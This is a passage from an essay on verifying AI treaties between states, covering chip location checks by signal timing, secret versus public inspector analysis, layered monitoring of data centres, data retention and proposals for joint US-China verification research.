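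An open location check avoids most of this. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes a plan to verify the location of AI chips after they are sold. One way is to time a chip's reply to a signed message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. Knowing how the check works doesn't help a smuggler in Shanghai make a chip appear to be in Singapore. Only the chip's signing key has to stay secret, which still leaves the problems of protecting it from the chip's owner.

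Openness alone wouldn't make such a check acceptable. China criticised the American proposal even though lawmakers had made it publicly, because it would have helped enforce export controls that China opposes. A check required by a treaty might be more acceptable if both countries' chips carried it and both countries had examined its design.

### Keeping the analysis private

An inspector could instead be open about what it collects and keep its analysis secret. Private companies already do this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI publishes its method for tracking data centres with satellite pictures and public records, while the research company SemiAnalysis uses similar pictures for a model it sells to businesses. Under a treaty, the inspector might also have power readings, chip inventories and network records.

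Keeping the inspector's analysis program secret has some advantages. If the host learns that the inspector looks for a certain pattern in its power use, it can change the pattern from then on, but it can't change last year's readings. The inspector can write a new program and run it on the old data. Writing software is also much easier than inventing a new sensor and persuading the host to allow it into the building. A leak would still help the host, because it could design its next violation to evade the old program, and the inspector might not have thought of a better one.

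But a host that hands over data doesn't know how much the inspector will learn from it with a private program. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better analysis exposes more secrets unrelated to compliance. A series of simple statements about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Even very limited data might indicate when a new model will be ready if it is combined with satellite pictures, hiring and scientific publications. The host also has to consider what future AI systems could find in the data the inspector has stored.

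Daley thinks this can start a cycle. The host fears spying, so it provides less data. The inspector is then less certain that the host is complying, and politicians who dislike the treaty use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which make the host more afraid of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

Those who favour layering several methods draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Wasil and colleagues compare layering to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. Baker and colleagues would combine satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites. At declared data centres, they would use security cameras to check that nobody tampers with or removes chips, and separate checks to rule out hidden rooms. If three independent methods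 each have a 50% chance of finding a site, the site has a 12.5% chance of escaping all three.

The methods are rarely that independent, because a host that knows about all three will look for a way around several at once. Putting a site underground might defeat both ordinary and infrared pictures, leaving the host with a 50% chance of escaping the third method. A source the host doesn't know about is valuable because the host can't plan around it. But Daley expects combining sources to expose unrelated secrets, so an inspector can't get all the benefits of layering without giving the host some reason to fear it.

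The disagreement is sharpest over how long to keep old data. Keeping power readings for ten years lets both inspectors and spies reanalyze them with better programs. Deleting them after a year protects the host but removes the main advantage of private analysis. The inspectors might reasonably delete detailed readings early and keep hashes, which reveal little by themselves, for a long time.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the treaty's monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley admits that nobody has shown this to be possible against a state, and that it can't limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Private analysis is hard to reconcile with filterability because the host can't check what an unseen program infers. The host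 might accept a program that runs in the shared facility and reports only a pass or a fail, since each report can leak at most one bit. But few other governments would be persuaded by an unexplained "fail" from a program that nobody else may examine.

Secret analysis is also of little use in the political argument over whether a treaty's checks are good enough. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Supporters of an AI treaty would face similar demands for more certainty, and couldn't answer them in public with a method they had to keep secret.

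For this reason, Daley proposes testing the checks against agreed kinds of cheating and having independent teams repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust could run the most sensitive tests, keeping the details secret but publishing its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. This would keep the results from showing cheats how to evade the checks. But outsiders would have to take the panel's word, as they did with the companies that withheld their attacks on internet cryptography.

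*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 24 November 2026), by twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe, also favours joint work. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, describe three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on the checks themselves. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

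If American and Chinese engineers develop a verification method together, each country will know how it works before the first inspection. That leaves little room for secret methods in the shared equipment, though each government can still keep its own satellites and informants secret. Joint work also creates a risk that an engineer on either side will find a flaw and tell only their own government. The two countries would therefore need outside examiners as well as their own engineers to look for flaws, and a way to replace the equipment if someone finds one.
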